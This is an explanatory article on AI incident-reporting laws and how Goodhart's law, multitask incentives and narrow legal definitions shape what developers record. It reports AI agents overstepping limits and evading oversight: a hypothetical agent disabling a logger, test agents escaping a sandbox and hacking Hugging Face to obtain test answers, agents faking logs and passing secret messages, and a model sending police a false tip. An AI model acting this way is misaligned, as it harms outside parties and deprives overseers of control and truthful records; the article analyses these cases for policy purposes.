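# How Reporting Requirements Change What AI Developers Measure and Record

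## Reporting duties for AI developers and Goodhart's law

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about certain events or findings. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers have had such duties for decades, but they are new for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The European Union's duty took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. Officials can use individual reports as early warnings, and legislators and researchers hope to use the reports accumulated over the years to judge how safe the systems are.

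In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" so that the government and the public have accurate information. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Goodhart's law complicates both aims, because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are judged or controlled by it.

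A hypothetical case shows how a reporting duty can change a record. During a long coding test at a developer, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) switches off a logging tool that slows it down. With no reporting duty, the engineer on shift writes in the team's log, "agent killed the logger again, fourth time this month, fix permissions". Under a duty, the engineer fills in an incident form with the time the facts became known, who assessed them, and why the event does or does not qualify as reportable. A lawyer finds that the facts don't meet the legal definition and enters "configuration fault, not reportable". This entry is accurate and records times and names better than the old one. But it omits that this was the fourth time that month, and a researcher who later searches the log for agents that interfere with monitoring will miss the case.

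Such a form is plausible. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to have staff record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when reporting decisions were made, and to document their conclusion on whether the event meets the definition.

### The duties as they stood in December 2026

California and New York law both define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Developers must report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define this term identically. The definition sets a high threshold, requiring physical injury, mass harm, or a model that deceives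 its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | By when | Content | Penalty or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: binding since January 2026 | Any frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
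| New York, RAISE Act: binding from 1 January 2027 | Any frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The same four items | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation, large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315: binding from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state | Duty begins in 2027 | Little more than a date and a summary | Annual independent compliance audits from 2028 |
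| EU AI Act, Article 55: binding since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information on serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice: **voluntary** route to compliance with the Act | Companies that sign it, to the same authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Chain of events, harm, response and root cause, among other items | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
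| US practices for AI agents, October 2026: **voluntary** | Developers of advanced agents, to three federal agencies | No legal deadline | Information on control incidents and near-misses | None |
| US task force demand, October 2026: a duty in name, with **no stated enforcement** | AI developers, to federal officials | "Immediately" | Incidents involving their models | None specified |

California's statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents but allows fines only for large ones, and the National Law Review describes the same arrangement in New York. A smaller company that trains a frontier model therefore has a duty to report but faces no civil penalty under the same statute if it doesn't. Some summaries, however, limit the duty itself to large companies, including *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) for California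 and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) for New York.

The two states' reporting deadlines differ in starting point as well as length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so an undiscovered incident has no deadline. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did, which gives a company less room to wait for its own investigation to end. Both states accept amended reports. Both also require the same four items, as the text quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms, and a developer could cover all four in a paragraph.

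California separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing. The California Legislature set almost no rules on what records developers must keep. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the full text for five years. No clause requires it to keep its notes on events it judged not reportable, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to check those judgements later.

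The EU's reporting duty is broader on paper than California's. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The breach was therefore officially recorded in the EU but not in California. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that similar incidents in the future may fall outside the EU's duty too.

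In October 2026 the US federal government set out expectations for reporting AI incidents but did not make them law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy them. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) reports that the task force considers this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but identifies no mechanism for checking compliance and no sanction. Days later, the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out their key terms. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits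 or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs. This voluntary advice on record-keeping goes well beyond California's statute.

In mid-October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still weighing a mandatory system (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026), and a month later the reporting standards were still in progress. Several bills in Congress would mandate incident reports, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. More general rules already require some disclosures. Public companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding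 it material to investors. But Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that alarming behaviour in a test may trigger none of these rules if no data leaks and no investor or consumer is harmed.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated the idea behind Goodhart's law in *Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience* (1975). Researchers had estimated steady relations between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, and the Bank hoped to use them to steer the money supply. In the early 1970s the relations broke down. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His claim concerns a relation between two quantities, which can break down without anyone reporting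 false figures. Banks and depositors responded to new conditions, and the old relation no longer described what they did.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying social programmes. He wrote that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" under observation. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Detectives under pressure to raise it could offer a burglar lenient treatment in exchange for confessions to unsolved burglaries. This makes the statistic unreliable and also changes how the police treat burglars.

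The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from *"Improving Ratings"* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is the shortest of the three statements and the least guarded, since Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell described the effect as a matter of degree.

The three versions apply differently to incident reports. On Goodhart's version, a relation between the number of reports and the level of danger, observed while reporting was voluntary, may fail once reporting is compulsory. Campbell's version also covers the safety work itself, since engineers may come to test and log with the reporting form in mind. Strathern's wording fits least well, because no AI law sets a target number of incidents and no official has promised to reward a low count. The pressure on developers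 comes from what follows a report. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that do not, and Hoefer adds that a candid account of what failed, and of who knew it when, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer.

Strathern's sentence also implies that the measure was good before it became a target, and for AI this is doubtful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. CNA reports in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that several companies disclosed other breakouts by their agents in the months after the Hugging Face breach, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A reporting duty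 can distort a record like that and still improve it overall. How much a given duty distorts the record, and in which direction, is therefore an empirical question.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law. Each involves a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured directly. With reporting duties, the quantity of interest is the safety of a developer's systems, and the proxy is some feature of its reports, most simply their number.

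The *regressional* variant is a matter of plain statistics. Suppose that a developer's score on the proxy, M, is the sum of its true safety G and of independent noise X, that both vary normally across developers, and that all scores are measured from the average. The best estimate of true safety given a score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)).

If the noise varies as much as true safety does, a developer that looks ten points safer than average can be expected to be only five points safer. An agency that holds up the company with the fewest reports as a model for the others will therefore tend to overestimate that company's safety, because part of the low count reflects a quiet quarter or an easy run of tests. This error occurs even when nobody games the reports, and it shrinks as the record grows longer and luck averages out.

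In the *extremal* variant of Goodhart's law, the relation between a measure and what it stands for holds over the ordinary range but breaks at the extremes. Among developers that file between five and fifteen incident reports a year, those that file fewer may well have safer systems. A company that files none isn't necessarily safer still, because it may have no monitoring that could detect an incident. If officials treat the lowest count as the best, they will pick companies from the range where fewer reports no longer go with safer systems.

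The *causal* variant arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Reporting speed is one such proxy. Companies that reported quickly before any law required it probably did so because they had good logs and people who understood their systems. A 72-hour deadline makes all companies report quickly, but it doesn't improve their logs or expertise, and a company that lacks these can meet the deadline with a thin report that it amends later or not at all.

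Only the *adversarial* variant requires someone who knows the rule and has their own goal. A developer that wants to file few reports can study the definition of an incident and plan around it. For example, deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count as an incident, so a developer can file fewer reports by describing its test programmes broadly enough to cover most of the deception it is likely to see. Every statement in its paperwork may still be true. More reports of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the developer shapes them all in the same way.

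### The reporting chain

The variants describe how a proxy can fail but not where in a company's work the failure enters. For that it helps to follow one event on its way to the authority. It happens, somebody notices it, somebody classifies it as reportable, and somebody files a report. These steps make up the reporting chain, and they give a bookkeeping identity, which is this reference's own device and not a result from the literature:

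reports filed = events × share noticed × share of those classified as reportable × share of those filed.

The number of reports a developer files can be written as F = E × (N/E) × (C/N) × (F/C), where E is the number of events that officials would want to hear about if they knew of them, N is the number the developer notices, C is the number it classifies as reportable, and F is the number it files. E covers a wider class of events than any legal definition. The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity holds whenever the denominators are nonzero and requires no assumptions about behaviour. N/E is the detection rate. A developer may also file cases that are not events in this sense, and these need an added term. In California, members of the public may also report incidents, and the formula does not cover these reports because they bypass the developer.

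A reporting duty can change each factor, and it is meant to change the number of events. A company that would rather not explain a breakout to the state may give its agents fewer permissions, which leads to fewer breakouts. A duty can also shift events to models it doesn't cover. California's duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state only encourages reports for smaller ones. If a team runs a risky experiment on a smaller model, the duty no longer covers the event, but the event is just as dangerous.

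The detection rate can rise or fall. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026 agreed to announce, by the end of the year, a process for internal controls that keep models from reaching outside systems in unexpected ways. Better controls should reveal more events. Arnold and Llerena describe an incentive in the other direction. Where a duty applies only to the risk assessments a company carries out, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. Under a rule like California's, the reporting period also starts only when the company detects an event. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, that Anthropic detected it in late September, and that the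 police heard of it in early October. If such an event were reportable at all, the two months before detection would break no deadline.

The legal definition affects the record at the classification stage, where two careful people can disagree in good faith about the same log. The engineer and the lawyer in the invented case had the same facts, but the reporting duty changed whose judgment decided the entry, from the engineer's practical sense of what was worth writing down to the lawyer's reading of a statute.

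Misconduct is easiest to see at the filing step. A large developer that concludes in writing that an event is reportable, and then fails to report it, has broken the law and left proof. One would therefore expect large companies to report nearly all the events they judge reportable. One would also expect any pressure to keep the count down to act earlier, on what the company looks for and how it reads the definition, where a lower count breaks no rule. This is an inference from the incentives, and there are no public figures yet to test it on.

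A ban on lying doesn't reach the earlier steps either. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A team that never ran a test has made no statement about its result, and an analyst who took the narrower of two defensible readings has a good-faith defence. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised, aggregated account of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and the account will cover only the reports its staff have reviewed. Readers will see something close to F, while E and the three shares stay inside the companies.

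## How effort moves toward what must be reported

Reporting requirements cover certain events, and much safety work never uncovers one. A team that studies whether a chatbot harms users in mental distress may do useful work for years without finding a critical safety incident, and the state will not ask for its results. Once a reporting duty makes other safety work matter more to a company's lawyers and executives, that team has to compete for staff and computing time with colleagues whose results go to an authority.

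### Two tasks, one of them measured

The standard economic account of this competition is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper is an attempt to explain why so many employees receive a flat wage even when their employer could measure part of what they do. One of its examples is a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

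In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. Effort t₁ and t₂ costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer an expected benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees a noisy signal of the effort on task 1, with variance σ², and sees nothing of the effort on task 2. The wage is a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of the signal. Because the worker dislikes risk, to a degree r, a wage that depends on a noisy signal must be higher on average to be acceptable. The best rate of reward for task 1 is then

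α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast the cost of adding effort to each task rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the cost of adding effort to the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the same time and attention, and the employer should reward task 1 less, because extra time on it comes partly out of task 2. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward task 1 more than its own benefit would justify.

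Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an extreme case. A building contractor can focus on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or on working carefully, which the homeowner can't. The contractor can shift attention freely between the two, and a house built without any care is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to neglect careful work entirely, so the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

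A state does not pay developers for reports, but fines and closer scrutiny similarly raise a company's return on work that keeps its filings in order. The main difference from the model is that many safety researchers care about preventing the harm itself. The model partly allows for this, since its workers put in some effort without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. A reporting duty is more likely to move effort where managers set priorities by legal risk than where researchers choose their own problems.

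### An example with ten hours

Suppose a safety team has ten hours a week for two tasks. The reported task is assessing catastrophic risks, and California requires large developers to send the state summaries of these assessments. The unreported task is studying harm to distressed users. Each task adds to safety by the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour adds more than the ninth. Five hours on each gives a total of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, the most that ten hours can produce.

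If the reported task now counts three times as much in the team's priorities, the team chooses x, the hours on the reported task, to maximise 3√x + √(10 − x). At the best choice, one more minute is worth the same on either task, so 3/√x = 1/√(10 − x) and x = 9. The table shows how x changes with the weight on the reported task.

| Weight on the reported task | Hours, reported and unreported | Reported score | Unreported score | True total |
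|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 3.46 |

At a weight of 3, an official who sees only the reported score sees an improvement of about a third, while the true total has fallen by about a tenth. The loss is small at first, as doubling the weight lowers the total by only 5 per cent.

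The fall in the total depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hours stay fixed, but a duty may also persuade a company to hire. With the same threefold weight, 12.5 hours a week would restore the total to 4.47, and anything above that would leave the company safer than before, although still with a lopsided split. The second is that the team began with the right split. If it had been spending one hour on catastrophic risks and nine on harm to users, perhaps because user complaints reach the press, its total would have been 4.00, and a duty that evened out the split would raise it. Legislators often single out a risk because they think companies neglect it, and if they are right, some movement of effort is what they want.

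### When a proxy misleads and when it does no harm

The multitask model concerns people who change what they do. An official who compares developers by some score has a different problem, because the highest-scoring companies may not be the safest even if nobody reacts to the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out several cases. It writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between goal and proxy. It represents optimisation by keeping only values of M above a threshold m, then raising m without limit.

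They distinguish four outcomes by what happens above the bar. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal and the average goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation falls to zero, so the proxy can no longer be used to tell which of two excellent cases is better, but the average goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the average goal stays below some limit that is less than its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum, so the cases with the highest proxy scores are the worst ones.

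Their benign result assumes that G and ξ follow a joint normal distribution and that the goal varies more than the gap does. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the gap and c their covariance, then for a high bar

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When the goal and the gap are unrelated, c is zero and the multiplier is the same share of variance as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If a exceeds b, the multiplier is positive however the two are related. Otherwise, it can be negative. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the gap has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each additional point on the proxy goes with a quarter of a point less safety.

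That arithmetic matters for incident reports because the gap between reported and actual safety probably depends on how safe the developer is. If developers that file few reports because they monitor poorly are also less safe, the reports overstate safety most where it is lowest, so the error has a negative covariance with safety. It is unknown whether this covariance is strong enough to reverse the ranking of companies.

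Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case has the same structure in a sharper form. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so very high values are rare. The gap has a heavy tail, so extreme values turn up far more often than under a normal curve, and large gaps come with low values of the goal. Above a high bar m, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b now means a thinner tail for the gap. With b = 3, doubling the bar cuts the average goal to a quarter. With b = 4, it falls to an eighth. A thinner tail therefore makes the outcome worse in this example. Earlier work had found the reverse for gaps unrelated to the goal, where a heavy-tailed gap combined with a light-tailed goal produced only the weak effect.

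These results describe selection from a fixed population as the bar rises, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they did not consider malicious or adversarial players. They also note that nobody observes the goal or the gap in real settings, so one cannot tell which of the four outcomes applies just by looking at a reporting regime. The mathematics shows that the outcome depends on whether the least safe companies have the largest errors in their favor.

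### Weak standards that lower safety

Both models so far treat each developer in isolation, but usually one company trains a general model and others adapt it for uses such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a rule that sets a minimum safety level in such a supply chain. A generalist first brings the technology to safety level β₀, and a specialist then raises it to β₁. They share revenue that grows with the final level, and each pays a cost that rises with the square of its own contribution.

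In the simplest version, with all cost and revenue parameters equal to 1 and revenue split evenly, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 0.49 and requires nothing from the generalist. The specialist will meet this floor even if it has to do all the work, because its half of the revenue still just covers the cost. The generalist therefore contributes nothing and still collects half the revenue. Its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

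The fall in safety can be larger. With the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the generalist withdraw, and the product ends at the floor, so a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist keeps investing and the rule changes nothing. A floor at or above 0.50 cannot make safety worse. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor of this kind exists in every one-dimensional game with quadratic costs in which the two companies share revenue. Such a floor must apply only to the specialist and lie below the level the companies would have reached without it.

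The proposed remedy, a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, doubles final safety to 1 and raises each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the floors, both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so. The floors require both to invest more.

Laufer and colleagues model a minimum standard whose level everyone can observe, rather than a duty to report incidents to an authority. Their finding that regulation can backfire concerns rules that reach only companies further down the chain, whereas the frontier AI laws put the reporting duty on the company that trains the AI model. The finding would bear more closely on a future law that required hospitals and banks to report incidents with AI agents, but not the agents' developers. The developers could then spend less on monitoring and leave their customers to detect failures.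 This is an analogy, and Laufer and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate how large such an effect would be.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools offer a direct test of whether effort shifts toward what is measured. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the Chicago public schools, where a district reform in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002 both tied consequences for schools to the number of pupils who reached a set standard. Under such a rule, a school gained nothing by helping a very weak pupil who would still fail or a strong one who would pass anyway.

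Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with pupils who took them before the results carried those consequences. They sorted the pupils into ten groups by earlier test scores, so that they could compare pupils with similar past results. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range but not in the bottom two groups. The pass mark also differed between programmes, grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted attention toward whichever pupils were near it. This last comparison makes the case much stronger, because a general change in Chicago schools in 1996 or 2002 could explain why some pupils improved but would not easily explain why the gains varied with the pass mark.

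The reforms helped many children, and a count of pupils who passed would have shown a real improvement. But parents would have learned little from that count about the weakest pupils, the ones the reformers had in mind when they named the law. The pupils correspond to the tasks in the ten-hour example, and the pass mark gives a high weight to some pupils and almost none to others.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

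The evidence from English hospitals is more divided. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times and published ratings of each hospital organisation, and managers who missed the targets risked their jobs. The other parts of the United Kingdom did not impose the same sanctions. *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a 2014 case study from the London School of Economics, treats the four national health services as a natural comparison because they were very similar apart from how governments managed them. It quotes the health writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily".

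Bevan and Hood (*What's Measured Is What Matters*, 2006) accept that reported waits improved. The share of patients spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in the spring of 2004. But they challenge two assumptions behind the policy, that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole and that gaming doesn't matter. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their recorded times. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met the target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Hospital staff linked the delays to loss of vision in 25 patients over two years.

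The ambulance services' falsified times corrupt the record of the measured task. The eye hospital's cancelled follow-ups are a direct example of the multitask model, since a clinic hour given to a new patient is taken from a returning one. In a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital reports that it met a target, outsiders cannot distinguish four possibilities: performance is good everywhere, performance is good only where it is measured, the hospital met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or the hospital missed the target and concealed it.

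*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Steven Kelman and John Friedman, 2009) examined the four-hour waiting-time target for emergency departments between 2003 and 2006. It tested whether waits fell, whether hospitals cut effort on work that the target ignored, and whether they made waits look shorter than they were. Waits improved dramatically, and the data showed none of the harmful effects that critics of the target had predicted.

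Part of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of evidence used. Bevan and Hood drew on inspections, audits and testimony about the whole system of targets, which can prove that gaming happened but not how common it was. Kelman and Friedman ran statistical tests on one target. Such tests can show that side effects were small on average, but they can miss serious ones at a single eye hospital. They also depend on data that hospitals record, and according to Bevan and Hood, no usable data exist for the largest category of health care, which includes the clinical quality of much treatment.

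The tasks differed as well. To move emergency patients through in four hours, a hospital needs quicker tests, free beds and enough doctors, and these help most patients whether or not a target covers them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ was probably negative there, meaning that work on the target made other work easier, and positive in the eye clinic, where it made other work harder. Health spending was also growing fast in those years, so hospitals could often add hours instead of moving them. I expect AI developers' effort on unreported work to depend on the same two conditions, whether reported work makes it easier and whether developers can add hours, rather than on the wording of a reporting form.

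### Where developers' safety effort goes

The evidence is much thinner for AI developers. Legislators have singled out a short list of dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. The EU's Code of Practice names a similar set and adds harmful manipulation. Bias, privacy and the effects of long conversations on vulnerable users are largely outside these lists.

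Published evaluations show the same pattern. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers' staff indicated that disclosures on topics such as data sources and moderation labour often got low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depended on them.

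The interviews fit the multitask model well, because they describe people who rank their work by who will ask for it. The decline is harder to attribute to reporting duties. The study appeared in November 2025, before California's duty began and only three months after the EU's did, so most of the reports it covers predate both.

The companies had chosen their priorities before California passed its law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, focused on weapons of mass destruction and on models that act autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed in December 2023 and tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. California later required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. If a 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) gives most of its pages to weapons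 and cyberattacks, the law may be the cause, but the companies' earlier choices may equally have shaped the law.

Growing capabilities could also have prompted companies and legislators to act at the same time, making the laws' effect look larger than it was. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A company with that concern would test more for biological risk with or without a statute. Early adjustment can instead hide a law's effect. Companies knew the text of the EU's AI Act a year before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and any that adjusted early would show little change when the duties took effect. New York's and Illinois's duties have yet to begin, so any response to them so far is anticipation.

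System cards are also an imperfect record of effort. California requires developers to publish certain information when they release a new frontier model, so a longer section on catastrophic risk may describe tests that the company already ran but didn't publish. Similarly, a shrinking share of pages on bias doesn't prove that the bias team has shrunk. Staff hours and computing time for each area of risk, before and after a reporting requirement took effect, would show whether effort had moved, but companies rarely publish these figures.

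Persuasion offers a better test of the reporting rules' effect than dates alone. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks that its framework tracks and said it would handle it through other policies. Three months later the EU's Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI signed. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. If companies that signed the Code now test for manipulation more than comparable companies that did not, while their work on risks outside the Code stays level or shrinks, the reporting rules become a much more plausible cause of the shift. Companies chose whether to sign, so this comparison would still need care, but it separates the effect of the rule from that of the year, as the moving pass mark did in Chicago.

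## How the definition of a reportable event sorts what gets counted

When a developer's staff notice that an AI agent has done something it shouldn't, they must then decide whether the event is reportable. In the reporting chain, this decision sets C/N, the share of noticed events that a company classifies as reportable. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their agents break out. A legal definition can also keep most events out of the record before any company tries to influence the count.

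### The four kinds of critical safety incident

In California, New York and Illinois, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it falls into one of four categories. The wording below comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written shortly before the bill became law.

| Category | Key words | What must also be true |
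|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Somebody died or was injured as a result |
| Catastrophe | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The harm has happened |
| Loss of control | "loss of control of a frontier model" | Somebody died or was injured as a result |
| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | It happened outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

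A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

Only the deception category covers an event that has hurt nobody. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, the developer does not have to report the theft under these laws until someone is injured.

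A harm requirement makes the record more reliable because deaths and injuries leave traces outside the company, in hospital files and police reports, so a developer can't easily leave them out by classifying them differently. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the public and the government will usually know about mass harm already, so the report adds little.

California's legislators arrived at this definition by narrowing earlier ones. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted in ways no user had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was also broader at first. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also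 dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and replaced public disclosure of companies' assessments of their internal models with confidential summaries. The developer Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it even after these changes.

### The Hugging Face breach, category by category

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to get an accurate result. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with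 internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The breach clearly falls outside the three categories that require harm. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out loss of control and theft of weights. The conduct matches two of the three routes to catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

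That leaves deception, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena consider one at a time. One is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July they thought this was arguable, because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. The case has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in late August the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which would directly subvert monitoring.

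Commentators disagree about whether the breach is exempt because it happened during a test. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that the exemption covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task. Their reading is closer to the statute's wording.

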